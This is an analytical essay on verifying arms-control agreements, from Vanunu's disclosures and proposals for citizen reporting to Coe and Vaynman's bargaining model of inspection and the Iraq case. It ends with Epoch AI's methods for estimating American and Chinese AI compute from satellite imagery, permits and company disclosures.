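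Mordechai Vanunu, a technician at Israel's Dimona nuclear plant until 1985, took about 60 photographs inside the plant and gave them to the *Sunday Times* of London. While the newspaper was checking his account with nuclear physicists, an Israeli agent persuaded him to travel to Rome. Israeli agents drugged him there on September 30, 1986, and took him to Israel by ship. The *Sunday Times* published the story on October 5. An Israeli court convicted him in a closed trial and sentenced him to 18 years in prison, and he spent more than 11 of them in solitary confinement. Since his release in 2004, Israel has restricted his travel and his contacts with foreigners.

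By 1986 foreign governments already knew roughly what Israel was doing, so Vanunu's main contribution was evidence of scale. His photographs and testimony settled what the plant was for, but its output remained uncertain. He reported that the plant separated about 40 kilograms of plutonium a year. A reactor of this kind makes roughly 0.9 grams of plutonium a day for each megawatt of heat. It would make about 7 kilograms a year if it ran for 300 days at 26 megawatts, the power Israel had acknowledged. To make 40 kilograms, it would need about 150 megawatts. Either Israel had greatly understated the reactor's power or Vanunu, though honest, had given too high a figure. The *Sunday Times* estimated that Israel had 100 to 200 weapons, while independent researchers have since usually estimated about 90.

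Israel had not violated the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, because it had never joined, and the United States did nothing. Norway had sold Israel 20 tons of heavy water for the reactor in 1959, on condition that Israel use it peacefully, and it demanded an inspection after Vanunu's disclosures. Israel refused, but in 1990 it agreed to sell about half of the heavy water back.

### How many people must know a secret

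A secret program's risk of exposure depends more on how many people understand it than on how many work on it. Suppose each person who understands it has a one-in-a-thousand chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others. If *n* people understand it, the chance of at least one report that year is 1 − 0.999^*n*, which is 63 percent for 1,000 people and less than 1 percent for six. If fear makes each person 20 times less likely to report it, the chance for 1,000 people falls to about 5 percent. The Manhattan Project employed more than 100,000 people but told only a small fraction of them what it was for.

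A closed state can tell fewer people about a secret program and make each of them less likely to talk. After signing the 1972 convention that banned biological weapons, the Soviet Union built a secret program that employed tens of thousands. Western governments were suspicious but had little proof until Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of the program's institutes, defected to Britain in October 1989. The American and British ambassadors confronted Moscow in May 1990. Pasechnik's evidence came at least 15 years after the violations began, but unlike Ossietzky and Vanunu, he took it to a government that wanted to use it and could protect him.

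### Inspection by the people

In the late 1950s several American researchers proposed using disarmament treaties to make such reports legal and more frequent. Melman called his version "inspection by the people". He first estimated the labor that a secret missile force would require. An intercontinental missile cost about $2 million and an hour of labor about $5, so each missile represented some 400,000 hours, or 200 years of one person's work. He thought that 200 to 400 missiles could devastate a large country. Building them would take 40,000 to 80,000 years of work by people in many trades, any one of whom could defect and reveal the whole effort.

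Under Melman's plan, a treaty would oblige citizens to report violations to an international inspectorate. The inspectorate would get radio time and newspaper space in each country to explain the treaty and describe suspicious signs, such as factories making parts to the exact dimensions a missile needs. Citizens would report by mail. To check that the government was not intercepting these letters, inspectors would constantly post test letters to themselves from across the country, using special inks and papers to reveal tampering. The inspectors would also protect informants and help them move abroad.

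Melman had polling organizations ask people in six countries about the idea in 1958. The table shows the percentage who answered favorably.

| Country | Wanted worldwide inspection | Wanted a duty to report | Would report a violation themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 70 | 73 | 80 |
| Britain | 72 | 54 | 50 |
| France | 85 | 74 | 63 |
| West Germany | 92 | 86 | 73 |
| India | 78 | 71 | 63 |
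| Japan | 91 | 80 | 83 |

Scientists and engineers, who would be most likely to recognize a violation, were more willing than other people to report one. Melman accepted that many would not do what they had told a pollster, but thought that even half of them would be enough. Portnoy found a more serious flaw in the last question, which asked whether people would report that "someone" in their country was secretly making forbidden weapons. It is unclear how many realized that this might mean their own government. Reporting a criminal gang would take much less courage than Ossietzky or Vanunu needed.

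### Questioning officials

Lewis Bohn, who worked at the RAND Corporation, a research institute with close ties to the US Air Force, had proposed similar ideas in 1956. He wanted inspectors to question the people most likely to know about violations, as well as rely on volunteers. RAND's *Psychological inspection* (1960) described this as looking for violations in people rather than places. The method could apply to almost any banned activity, including research and hidden stockpiles that cameras would miss.

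Feld wrote in Daedalus that inspectors would first work out which officials, scientists and engineers would have to know about a violation, and then interview them. He suggested studying lie detectors, drugs and hypnosis, though he added that constitutions and civilized standards of conduct would limit their use. Inspectors could also keep a census of specialists and notice if many disappeared from civilian work. For this they would need university records, because a government could send new graduates straight into secret laboratories.

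Lie detectors were a weak foundation for the plan. If 10 of 1,000 officials knew of a violation and a test was right 90 percent of the time, it would flag 9 of the 10 but also 99 officials who knew nothing. Officials could also learn to defeat the test. In a small experiment at Fordham University in the early 1960s, examiners correctly identified a volunteer's secretly chosen number 75 to 80 percent of the time. When volunteers tensed their muscles to mislead the examiners, the rate fell to between 10 and 20 percent. A closed state could train its officials in such tricks and choose which officials the inspectors met.

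### Rewards and a game with hidden bombs

The lawyers Grenville Clark and Louis Sohn wrote citizen reporting into a proposed revision of the United Nations Charter. *Societal Verification* (Rotblat, 1993) reprinted their text, which required anyone who knew of a violation to report it immediately to a UN inspection service. It also prohibited governments from punishing informants and promised informants rewards, as well as asylum for them and their families. Bohn wanted treaties to go further and require each government to make concealing a violation a crime and to publicize that law at home. Failing to publicize it would itself be a major violation.

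The physicist Leo Szilard proposed a tax-free reward of a million dollars for informants who revealed hidden bombs. The president would tell Americans on television that overzealous officials might be hiding bombs and that finding them was a patriotic duty. An informant could take the money and live in luxury abroad. In *On Disarmament*, Szilard (1961) saw two weaknesses in the plan. If there were no hidden bombs, people would soon stop looking. And if a Soviet leader made the same speech, his audience would hardly believe that any agency had acted against orders.

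Szilard therefore suggested that the United States hide some bombs as a game. Committees of three to seven people would each hide a bomb or rocket and receive a bonus equal to their salary for every year it stayed hidden. Each committee would write down how it had hidden the weapon, seal the record in an envelope, and deposit it with an international commission, along with many envelopes containing blank paper. Citizens who found a bomb would earn a reward. Other countries could open some of the remaining envelopes at random to estimate how many bombs were still hidden. If 5 of 50 opened envelopes contained a record and 1,000 envelopes remained, about 100 bombs were probably still hidden.

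The game would measure how well Americans could find illegal bombs. If they found half of the hidden bombs each year, a bomb would have a one-in-four chance of staying hidden for two years, and three bombs hidden separately would have a 1.6 percent chance of all staying hidden that long. Szilard argued that the government could not hide an illegal bomb any better than the committees hid theirs. But a government that meant to cheat might keep its best hiding places out of the game.

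### Reporting from inside a closed state

In September 1960 a scientist asked Nikita Khrushchev whether he would let the whole population report violations to an international agency. Khrushchev answered that he was ready to sign such a proposal at any time, according to a newspaper report that Portnoy quotes. Szilard spoke with Khrushchev on October 5 and came away believing that Moscow would consider the idea seriously. He was less sure that the Soviet government could convince its citizens that it wanted them to report. Khrushchev's answer did not commit him to anything, and no treaty ever tested whether he would act on it.

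Melman expected little help from Soviet citizens as long as they were afraid to criticize their government, and thought inspectors would have to do nearly all the work themselves. Portnoy doubted that a legal duty to report violations would change this. If the law required people to report but their superiors told them to keep quiet, most would probably do nothing. A hostile government could also stop an informant from collecting a reward or leaving the country. And Soviet officials told each worker so little that many might not realize they were helping to commit a violation.

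The political scientist Ithiel de Sola Pool took the opposite view in the same Daedalus issue as Feld, arguing that Soviet citizens might be at least as willing to help foreign inspectors as people in free countries, provided the police did not terrorize them. Many loved their country but thought of the government as "they", and some slipped unsigned notes to foreign visitors. Pool also expected official propaganda to constrain the government that issued it. If Soviet leaders kept telling people to cooperate with inspectors, some technicians would take them at their word, and the secret police would find it harder to organize a violation. For the same reason, he expected the Kremlin to reject free contact at first.

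Rotblat, who shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995, revived these ideas after the Cold War under the name "societal verification". He had in mind a treaty abolishing nuclear weapons, under which even a few hidden bombs would matter. He accepted the general view that citizen reporting would work badly in a dictatorship, but thought a treaty could improve its chances. If Saddam Hussein's Iraq refused to join, he argued, other countries would assume it wanted a bomb and impose sanctions. If it joined, it would have to accept monitoring offices on its territory, and a few genuine reports would be enough to start an investigation.

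Rotblat did not explain how an Iraqi could visit such an office without the police noticing. A defection from Iraq two years later showed both how useful an informant could be and how much danger he faced. Hussein Kamel, Saddam's son-in-law and the former head of his weapons programs, fled to Jordan in August 1995 and talked to UN inspectors. Iraq then handed over many documents and admitted loading biological agents into weapons. Kamel returned home the following February after Saddam promised to pardon him, and gunmen killed him within days. He had been able to escape because he belonged to the ruling family, and an ordinary technician would have had much less chance.

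### False reports

Rewards and asylum also attract liars. An Iraqi engineer code-named Curveball, who sought asylum in Germany in 1999, falsely claimed that Iraq had mobile laboratories for biological weapons, and the United States used his story to justify invading Iraq in 2003. Rotblat had warned that payments might encourage false reports and that a cheating government might deliberately flood the system with them. He wanted the authorities to ignore anonymous reports, investigate each informant and perhaps punish deliberate lies. These rules would deter hoaxes, but they would also deprive people in a closed state of anonymity, their best protection. Bohn had proposed telephone offices so that people could report anonymously.

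Portnoy thought an international body could handle many weak complaints. The European Commission on Human Rights had received about 4,600 applications since 1953 and had rejected about 95 percent without asking the government concerned to respond. For arms control, he suggested passing each report to the accused country's rival, which could compare it with satellite photographs and other intelligence before demanding an explanation. But this would give the rival any legitimate military secrets in the report and an excuse to demand inspections that it could use for spying. Portnoy therefore wanted governments to use citizen reporting only as a supplement until they had learned to trust it.

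He proposed trying it with a ban on MIRVs, the multiple warheads that satellites could not count. To check Soviet compliance, the United States would rely mainly on a ban on testing them, which it could monitor from outside, while the Soviet Union would rely mainly on American openness.

### From informants to public data

Plans for abolishing nuclear weapons continued to include citizen reporting. TRANSCEND's *Protecting Whistleblowers* describes a model convention that would protect people who report violations and give them a right to asylum. More recent work has relied less on insiders. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Redefining Societal Verification* considers how outside experts could use commercial satellite images and social media to supplement government monitoring. Bansak (2012) describes ideas for mobile phone sensors that would let ordinary people help detect violations, but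 is not entirely optimistic about them.

These methods are safer than asking a technician to smuggle out photographs, but a government can still censor social media and control which phones its citizens use. *Revisiting Societal Verification for Nuclear Non-proliferation and Arms Control* (Al-Sayed, 2022) observes that the new tools have encouraged the belief that more transparency will almost certainly bring safety from nuclear danger. An article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* points out that transparency could also increase the danger, because people checking on disarmament might learn how to design a nuclear weapon and pass that knowledge to a country without one. Some of the photographs Vanunu gave to the *Sunday Times* showed models of weapon parts.

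## Why inspection costs a closed state more

Inspectors can learn more than they came to check, just as Vanunu's photographs revealed more than whether Israel was making nuclear weapons. Coe and Vaynman built a formal bargaining model of this problem, the transparency–security trade-off. Their model suggests that a closed state usually has more to lose from inspection than an open one, though some of their historical evidence complicates that conclusion.

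### Two states and a secret program

In the model, two states dispute something valuable, such as territory. One, the monitoring state, fears that the other, the arming state, will build new weapons and then demand more. In each round, the monitoring state either proposes a division or takes a costly action, such as an invasion, sanctions, a plot against the rival government or an arms build-up of its own. The model treats all of these alike, as "conflict". If the monitoring state proposes a division, the arming state decides whether to admit monitors, whether to accept the proposal, and then whether to invest secretly in weapons.

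If the investment fails, the arming state has to try again. If it succeeds, everyone finds out immediately, because the newly armed state wants to use its strength in bargaining. Until then, the monitoring state may detect the attempt, and is more likely to do so with inspectors than with unilateral monitoring alone.

Without a deal, the arming state arms and keeps monitors out, because they would learn things that could hurt it in a conflict. It has no need to hide that it is arming, since in the model both states expect it to.

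A deal can spare both states the burdens of arming and conflict. Under the deal, the monitoring state makes more generous offers as long as it sees no sign of arming. The deal works only if the arming state finds cheating too risky and the monitoring state does not learn so much that it would rather attack. If inspectors could learn only whether the arming state was complying, a deal would be possible however tempting it was to cheat.

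### The conditions for a deal

The exact conditions use these symbols:

- δ is the present value of one unit received in the next round. The disputed issue is worth 1 per round, so its total value is 1/(1 − δ).
- λ is the chance that an investment in arms succeeds in a given round, and k is its cost.
- τ is the chance of detecting an investment that has not yet succeeded.
- N is the arming state's value once it has the new weapons, and P is its value if the other state catches and punishes it.
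- S is the surplus from a deal, meaning the total value minus what the two states would get if the deal broke down.

A deal without inspection (Proposition 2 in the article) is possible if and only if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(N − P) − k

The left side is what the arming state expects to lose from one secret attempt, and the right side is what it expects to gain. S is the largest reward the monitoring state can offer for compliance. The arming state loses this reward if its attempt succeeds, which ends the deal, or if the attempt fails and the monitoring state detects it.

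A deal with inspection (Proposition 3) has to meet the same condition, with a higher τ and with values for S and P that reflect what inspectors have learned. It also has to meet a second condition:

M ≤ 1/(1 − δ) − [λN + (1 − λ)C − k/δ]

M is the monitoring state's value from conflict after inspection, and C is the arming state's value without a deal if it has kept its secrets. The expression in square brackets is the value the arming state could expect if it expelled the inspectors and armed openly. A deal must give each state at least as much as its best alternative, so the two alternatives cannot add up to more than the total.

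### An illustrative example

Suppose δ is 0.95, which makes the total value 20, and λ and k are both 0.1. Conflict is worth 10 to the monitoring state and 8 to the arming state, whose value rises to 16 once it has armed. With these invented numbers, the monitoring state would choose conflict over letting its rival arm, so the surplus from a deal is 20 − (10 + 8) = 2.

A secret attempt to arm has an expected gain of 0.95 × 0.1 × (16 − 8) − 0.1 = 0.66. The reward at stake is 0.95 × 2 = 1.9, so for the expected loss to offset the gain, the chance of losing the reward must be at least 0.66/1.9, or about 0.35. This requires a detection chance of about 0.27. A state with a baseline observability of 0.6 could therefore make a deal without inspectors, but a state at 0.1 would need them.

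Suppose the state at 0.1 admits inspectors, and each unit of added detection moves *s* units of conflict value from that state to the monitoring state. If *s* is 5, raising detection by 0.2 moves one unit of conflict value. Under the second condition, the monitoring state's conflict value may not exceed about 11.3.

| *s* | Detection needed | Monitoring state's conflict value | Is a deal possible? |
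|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.27 | 10.0 | Yes |
| 5 | 0.34 | 11.2 | Just |
| 10 | 0.49 | 13.9 | No |

As *s* rises, the deal requires more detection because a monitoring state that has grown stronger must receive more to leave its rival alone. That leaves less to reward the arming state, while the prize for successful arming stays at 16. The deal fails once *s* exceeds about 5.3.

The closed state's loss from inspection equals *s* times the difference between the detection needed and its baseline observability. Because its baseline is low, it loses more than an open state would, even if inspectors learn no more per visit. Better satellites can help by raising the baseline, even if inspectors are still needed. At *s* = 10, raising it from 0.1 to 0.22 would make a deal with inspection possible, although 0.22 is still too low for a deal without inspection.

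Most treaties bind both sides, and in an online appendix Coe and Vaynman extend the model to two states that can both arm. The surplus must then be divided so that both comply. If each faced the temptation in the example, a state whose cheating would be detected with probability 0.9 would need 0.76 of the 2 units to comply, while a state at 0.55 would need 1.17. The state that is easier to watch may therefore get the smaller share. This disadvantage of openness is separate from the three familiar complaints about arms control.

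### Why a free press reduces the risk

Coe and Vaynman compare two imaginary states. In one, a free press reports on military, economic and political affairs, and civilian firms with no security role own the sites to be inspected. Inspectors there would learn little that the press had not already reported. In the other, the government controls the press, and the army runs the sites and helps keep the government in power. Inspectors there might learn about the state of the economy, government corruption, discontent among officers and the quality of other weapons.

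Some of these discoveries threaten the rulers more than the country. Egel and Vaynman (2021) write in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy* that Soviet leaders in the early Cold War worried that openness to Western audiences would make Soviet citizens doubt the system's authority. Inspectors' findings may also embarrass an elected government, but the worst likely consequence is losing an election.

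The two sides of the comparison differ in both press freedom and site ownership. A free press makes inspection less harmful only for information that it prints. In 1951 a CIA study recommended limiting inspections to protect American secrets, although it found no other way to be sure of Soviet compliance. American officials retreated from "anytime, anywhere" inspection in 1987 for similar reasons. *s* could be as high at an American stealth aircraft plant as at a comparable Soviet factory.

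The model also implies that two open rivals should reach arms agreements more easily than a pair that includes a closed state. Coe and Vaynman left that prediction for others to test. It will be hard to test, because few pairs of democracies have been serious military rivals.

### Iraq from 1990 to 2003

After the Gulf War of 1991, the United Nations required Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. Iraq secretly destroyed its stocks that year, and by 1996 it had suspended its programs. The United States invaded in 2003, believing the programs still existed. Coe and Vaynman ask why the two countries did not make a deal in which Iraq proved that it had disarmed and the United States left it alone.

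Unilateral monitoring could not support such a deal. Iraq had hidden much of its nuclear program before the war, and it still had the scientists to restart it. More intrusive inspection might have settled the question, but it endangered Saddam Hussein. The United States was helping his domestic opponents, and the CIA had penetrated the inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. Inspectors needed access to presidential palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work but were also where Saddam lived. They also needed to question the Special Security Office, which had concealed the weapons programs and also protected Saddam. Almost all the visits Iraq obstructed involved such sites. On captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether accepting the inspectors' latest request would put the regime at risk.

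In the example's terms, *s* was very high because the same buildings and people held both kinds of secret. Coe and Vaynman conclude that without the trade-off Iraq would have accepted full inspection and there would have been no war. They point out that American searchers covered the country at modest cost after the invasion. But those searchers worked under a military occupation, so their success is weak evidence of what inspectors could have achieved while Saddam was in power.

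*Sanctions with Inspectors*, a chapter on the same records, argues instead that Iraq withheld information in the 1990s mainly because its leaders did not believe the United States would ever let the sanctions end. In the spring of 1991 Hussein Kamel, who ran the weapons programs, told a senior scientist to declare only what the inspectors already knew about. That August Saddam complained that Iraq had given up everything and had not received "even a piece of bread." Iraqi officials feared that each new admission would bring more punishment.

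If this account is right, limiting inspectors to learning whether Iraq was complying would not have solved the problem, because Iraq doubted that it would be rewarded for complying. The chapter finds more support for the explanation that inspections endangered the regime in the period after 1998, when Washington had made clear that it wanted Saddam removed and that sanctions would last as long as he stayed in power. The two explanations overlap in this period, because a government that wants to overthrow its rival has little reason to reward compliance and strong reason to use what inspectors learn.

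American motives for the war matter too. Stieb (2023), in *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?*, divides scholars into those who emphasize fear of Iraqi weapons and terrorism and those who emphasize a wish to preserve American dominance. Better inspection might have prevented a war fought mainly over weapons, but it would have done much less to prevent one fought for dominance. Iraq readmitted inspectors in 2002, and the United States still invaded. The case is therefore good evidence that inspection can threaten a closed regime, but weaker evidence that this threat caused the war.

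### Warships and aircraft between the world wars

The naval treaties signed in Washington in 1922 and London in 1930 limited the size, guns and total tonnage of large warships, and held back naval competition until the mid-1930s without inspections. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, where spies and reporters could see it. The British Admiralty wrote in 1932 that inspection was clearly unnecessary for counting ships or measuring their guns. Spies could miss a small excess in tonnage, but the Admiralty did not think this mattered much.

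The same governments failed to limit armies and air forces. Factories that built civilian aircraft could soon switch to bombers, and conscription gave a country trained men it could recall quickly. Spies could not measure these reserves, so any limits would have required inspectors. British and French officials believed Allied inspection of Germany after 1919 had shown that inspection could work. They may have been too confident, because the German army was training pilots in the Soviet Union, beyond the inspectors' reach.

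Britain, an open society, opposed inspection because it had neglected its defenses. The Admiralty warned that some stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low, which was acceptable only while other countries did not know. If France saw what the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard", it might stop trusting Britain's promise to defend it against Germany. American officials also expected to lose more than they gained, since inspectors might show Japan how weakly the United States had defended the Philippines. France, another democracy, insisted on inspections because it wanted to be sure Germany stayed weaker.

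These cases support Coe and Vaynman's claim that the trade-off shapes which weapons states agree to limit, but they fit the comparison between open and closed states less well. Britain's free press and parliament had not revealed how empty its stores were, so an inspector could still do great harm. Open societies sometimes keep their weaknesses secret, and those can be the most valuable secrets a state has.

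The great powers could have avoided the problem by banning all motor vehicles, civilian as well as military. Spies might have been able to check such a ban, because they would not have had to work out what each vehicle was for. But no government was likely to give up cars and trucks to make verification easier.

### Technologies that are hard to tell apart

Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, trace the difference between battleships and aircraft factories to two properties of technology. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use. It depends on the technology's physical features, how states develop and deploy it, and how quickly they can convert it. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. When military and civilian versions look alike, inspectors have to look more closely. When a technology is widely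 used, inspectors checking one item see many others. In a drone factory, for example, they might learn about military drones that the treaty does not cover and the power systems of commercial models.

Vaynman and Volpe tested the idea on 24 technologies that modern states have used as weapons or weapons platforms. Five of these changed character over time, so the data set contains 29 episodes.

| | Easy to distinguish | Hard to distinguish |
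|---|---|---|
| **Narrow use** | 2 episodes, agreements in both (such as long-range missiles since 1970) | 6 episodes, agreements in 3 (such as nuclear technology) |
| **Wide use** | 16 episodes, agreements in all, though 3 had only terms imposed on defeated powers | 5 episodes, an agreement in 1 (biological weapons) |

Vaynman and Volpe use the term "dead zone" for technologies that are widely used and whose military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart. The only agreement covering such a technology, the Biological Weapons Convention, has no verification system. Civilian and military uses of nuclear technology are also hard to tell apart, since the same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb. But nuclear sites are separate from most other military activity, so inspectors learn little about the rest of a country's forces. In 1967, West German officials worried that Soviet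 inspectors would steal industrial secrets from West German nuclear plants, but they raised no wider military objection.

Space technology moved into the dead zone during the 1970s. A spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. In talks on anti-satellite weapons in 1978 and 1979, the Soviet Union repeatedly asked to include the American space shuttle, and the United States refused. The Reagan administration said in a 1984 report that inspections could reveal too much about American space systems. That report is weak evidence on its own, since many administration officials did not want any ban.

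Vaynman and Volpe find strong support for their theory in 23 of the 29 episodes and moderate support in one, and they consider the other five neutral. These figures may overstate the support, because the same researchers judged both the technologies and the outcomes. They also count motor vehicles as strong support, although they list no attempt to negotiate limits on them. That leaves four informative cases as evidence for the dead zone.

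The theory does not include whether a state is open or closed, but it fits into Coe and Vaynman's model. When a technology's military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart, detection without inspectors is less likely, and when the technology is widely used, *s* is higher. Both effects are worse for a state that publishes little.

Vaynman and Volpe expected AI to fall into the dead zone, because military and civilian systems would look alike and both would be widespread. They suggested regulating what states do with AI rather than what they have. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) agrees that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to work. But it argues that states might still control the development of superintelligence, a much narrower target, even if the trade-off is unfavorable.

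### False alarms

In Coe and Vaynman's model, the monitoring state may miss a violation but never sees one that did not happen. Yet their article's leading case, Iraq, ended in such a false alarm. In 2002 American intelligence concluded that Iraq was still pursuing banned weapons. It had almost no direct evidence and presumed that Iraq was hiding the weapons well.

"Unequal Openness" says that a modest rate of false alarms would make deals harder to sustain but would not change the results qualitatively. Its illustrative example suggests that even low rates can matter. If every alarm ends the deal for good and an honest state sets off a false alarm in 2 percent of rounds, the detection needed rises from 0.27 to 0.44. At 5 percent it reaches 0.70, which is too high for the open state at 0.6. Openness may even increase false alarms, because a free press prints rumors as well as facts.

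Governments usually investigate before they abandon a treaty, which reduces the damage, but investigating may require inspectors. In 1963, seismographs could not always distinguish an underground nuclear test from an earthquake. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) recalls that Khrushchev offered three inspections a year while Washington asked for seven. They failed to agree, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests.

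### More than one decision-maker

The model treats each state as a single actor with clear intentions. Saddam's Iraq came closer to one-man rule than most governments, but it did not behave like a single actor. Braut-Hegghammer (2020), in *Cheater's Dilemma*, found that the leadership persistently struggled to control its subordinates. Saddam ordered full cooperation with the inspectors in August 1995, but officials went on acting as if they had something to hide, according to the Belfer Center's announcement of a seminar on this research. Some feared that a new disclosure would anger him even if he had authorized it. Inspectors could easily mistake this fear for a policy of concealment.

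People within a government may also disagree about how much harm inspection would do. In the mid-1980s the Soviet political leadership concluded that its generals were resisting inspectors mostly to hide waste and incompetence. Inspection would embarrass the military without weakening the country much, so Gorbachev judged *s* to be lower than the generals had claimed.

The model's treatment of monitoring leaves out the Senate. Coe and Vaynman argue that domestic politics obstructs arms control only because the trade-off prevents the intrusive monitoring that would satisfy hawks. The dispute over anti-satellite weapons showed that this claim goes too far. Daley describes a cycle in which fear of spying limits access, opponents use the remaining uncertainty to demand more proof, and their demands increase the fear of spying.

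### What each side knows, and for how long

The model assumes that both states know how good the monitoring is and how damaging inspection would be, but in Iraq neither side knew both. The Foreign Service Journal (2010) reported that Saddam knew he had no weapons of mass destruction and felt that the Americans must know it too. If so, he had little reason to risk his safety to prove it. Senior American officials did not understand how dangerous he thought inspection was, and took his resistance as a sign of guilt.

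The model also keeps the chance of successful arming, λ, the same from round to round, although technology can change it. If λ doubled to 0.2 in the example, the detection needed for a deal without inspectors would rise from 0.27 to 0.68, so even the state where detection is 0.6 would have to admit some inspectors.

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, studies such a change in a model of a pause in AI development. Computing capacity keeps growing during the pause, so a country that cheats later can catch up with the leader faster. The other country then has less time to respond and needs more monitoring to deter cheating. In one illustrative calculation, the agreement remains worthwhile for both countries for 18.9 months, or for 31.8 months if monitoring costs half as much. Gan counts only the resources spent on monitoring and leaves out the secrets it exposes. Coe and Vaynman count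 the secrets but leave out the resources, because they consider an inspectorate's budget negligible beside the cost of an arms race. A closed state would have to consider both, so it would probably want to leave such an agreement sooner than an open one.

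## What outsiders can see of American and Chinese AI computing

How much inspection an AI agreement would need depends partly on baseline observability, or what outsiders can detect without inspection. Private researchers have been trying to count how many AI chips the United States and China have, using public sources. They know where many of the largest American data centers are and roughly what each contains. For China, they have a rough national total and much less detail, and American companies hold some of the missing information.

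Researchers usually measure compute in H100-equivalents (H100e). One H100e is the peak speed of Nvidia's H100 chip, about 2 × 10^15 eight-bit operations per second. The unit doesn't account for a chip's memory or software. Nvidia designed its H20 chip for the Chinese market to comply with American export controls, and each one counts as only 0.15 H100e. Yet *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an analysis in the technology newsletter ChinaTalk, describes the H20 as arguably better than the H100 at running trained models for users.

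### The American record

In their accounts, Microsoft reported capital spending of about $110 billion for 2025, Google $90 billion and Meta $72 billion. Oracle reported about $35 billion for the year to November. None of them reports how much of this went to AI chips. Amazon spent more than any of them, but a large part went to warehouses and other retail infrastructure.

Nvidia's accounts fill some of the gap. The company has told investors that its four or five largest customers provide about half of its data center revenue. The *Methodology* for the chip ownership dataset from Epoch AI, an organization that collects data on AI, explains how it combines such statements with analysts' estimates. For example, Epoch AI raised its figure for Meta's share of Nvidia's sales from 11 percent to about 13 percent because a constant share would have meant that Nvidia chips made up a shrinking part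 of Meta's spending in 2025, which seemed unlikely during an AI boom. By this method, Epoch AI estimates that the five companies owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

Epoch AI also tracks 96 individual data centers, most of them American, with a combined 15.1 gigawatts of IT power, the electricity available to the computing equipment alone. The *Methodology* for this dataset puts its coverage at 46 percent of the world's AI compute in December 2026, with a 90 percent confidence range of 30 to 79 percent. The dataset began with 13 American sites and covered about 15 percent.

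The researchers often start with a news story. After the *New York Times* mentioned Amazon data centers in Mississippi, they searched satellite images of Madison County and recognized buildings like those at an Amazon site in Indiana. Once they have found a site, they look for permits. Backup diesel generators pollute the air, so a company normally needs an air quality permit, and its application may include the number of generators, the owner's name and blueprints.

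Lawsuits can reveal what permits leave out. In April 2026, civil rights and environmental groups sued xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, over gas turbines in Southaven, Mississippi, that power its Colossus 2 data center across the state line. The groups alleged that xAI had no permits for the turbines, and they believed there were 33. The state regulator then confirmed 46, and Cleanview, which tracks energy projects, counted 59 in satellite images from mid-May. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, disclosed in a share prospectus that Anthropic was renting compute at Colossus.

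Much of American AI computing is still hidden from outsiders. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious cooling fans outside, although a single building can hold tens of thousands of chips. Sites below 100 megawatts are easy to overlook and may add up to a lot of compute. Cloud companies often keep their tenants' names secret.

### From cooling equipment to chips

Chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, so the cooling equipment outside a building gives a rough idea of the power used inside. Epoch AI estimates the capacity of each cooling unit from its type, size and number of fans. It multiplies this by the number of units and adjusts for heat from other equipment to estimate the power used by the computing equipment. It then divides by the power each chip needs, including its share of the server and network, to get the number of chips, and multiplies that by the speed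 of each chip to get the total compute.

Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* applies the method to a campus in Texas where Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them. The campus has eight similar buildings, with rows of chillers that each have 24 fans. Epoch AI had six figures for the total power of one building, ranging from 139 to 190 megawatts. It settled on 147, of which about 103 is IT power. An Nvidia B200 chip in this kind of server draws about 1,200 watts, or 2,090 with its share of the other equipment, so 103 megawatts could run about 49,000 chips, or roughly 125,000 H100e at about 2.5 H100e per chip. Epoch AI gives 127,000 per building, or just over a million for the campus.

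Oracle confirmed part of this estimate in September 2026, when it told investors that it had delivered six of the eight buildings, with 618 megawatts, or 103 per building. It gave no date for the other two. Epoch AI estimated that they opened around November 1, because in March the last building looked much as an earlier one had seven months before opening. A quarter of the campus's estimated compute therefore depends on a guess about the pace of construction. If the highest estimate of power were right and the racks held correspondingly more chips, the campus would have about 1.3 million H100e.

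Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* applies the same method to a site near Hohhot in Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI has no air permit or earnings call to check its estimates against, so it relies more on satellite images. Satellites record different colors at slightly different moments, so a spinning fan leaves colored traces in the image. These traces, along with water vapor above the cooling towers and cars parked outside, helped convince Epoch AI that three buildings were operating by August 2026. It estimated 170 megawatts of IT power and computing capacity equivalent to 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips.

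| | Abilene, Texas | Horinger, Inner Mongolia |
|---|---|---|
| Buildings counted as operating | 8, two of them by inference | 3 |
| Main evidence on power | Air permit, company figures, cooling equipment | Cooling equipment, some company disclosures |
| IT power | 824 megawatts | 170 megawatts |
| Assumed chips | Nvidia B200 and B300 | Huawei Ascend 910B and 910C |
| Compute | 1,019,000 H100e | 81,000 H100e |
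| Compute per megawatt | About 1,240 H100e | About 480 H100e |
| Known user | OpenAI | None |

Abilene has about five times as much power as Horinger but almost 13 times as much compute, because Epoch AI assumes its chips are much more efficient. The chips can't be seen from space, so Epoch AI infers which ones Horinger has from what Huawei was producing at the time. For another site in Inner Mongolia, Epoch AI assumes only the newer 910C chips and estimates about 560 H100e per megawatt. At that rate, Horinger would have 95,000 H100e.

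Epoch AI also assumes that the Horinger buildings are partly empty, and reduces its figures for the site, because operators reportedly use only about 76 percent of the rack space in the surrounding development zone. If Huawei had filled its own racks, the site would have about 107,000 H100e. The power estimate could also be wrong. Epoch AI expects its estimates of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth 80 percent of the time, which for Horinger means between 58,000 and 113,000 H100e even if every other assumption is correct.

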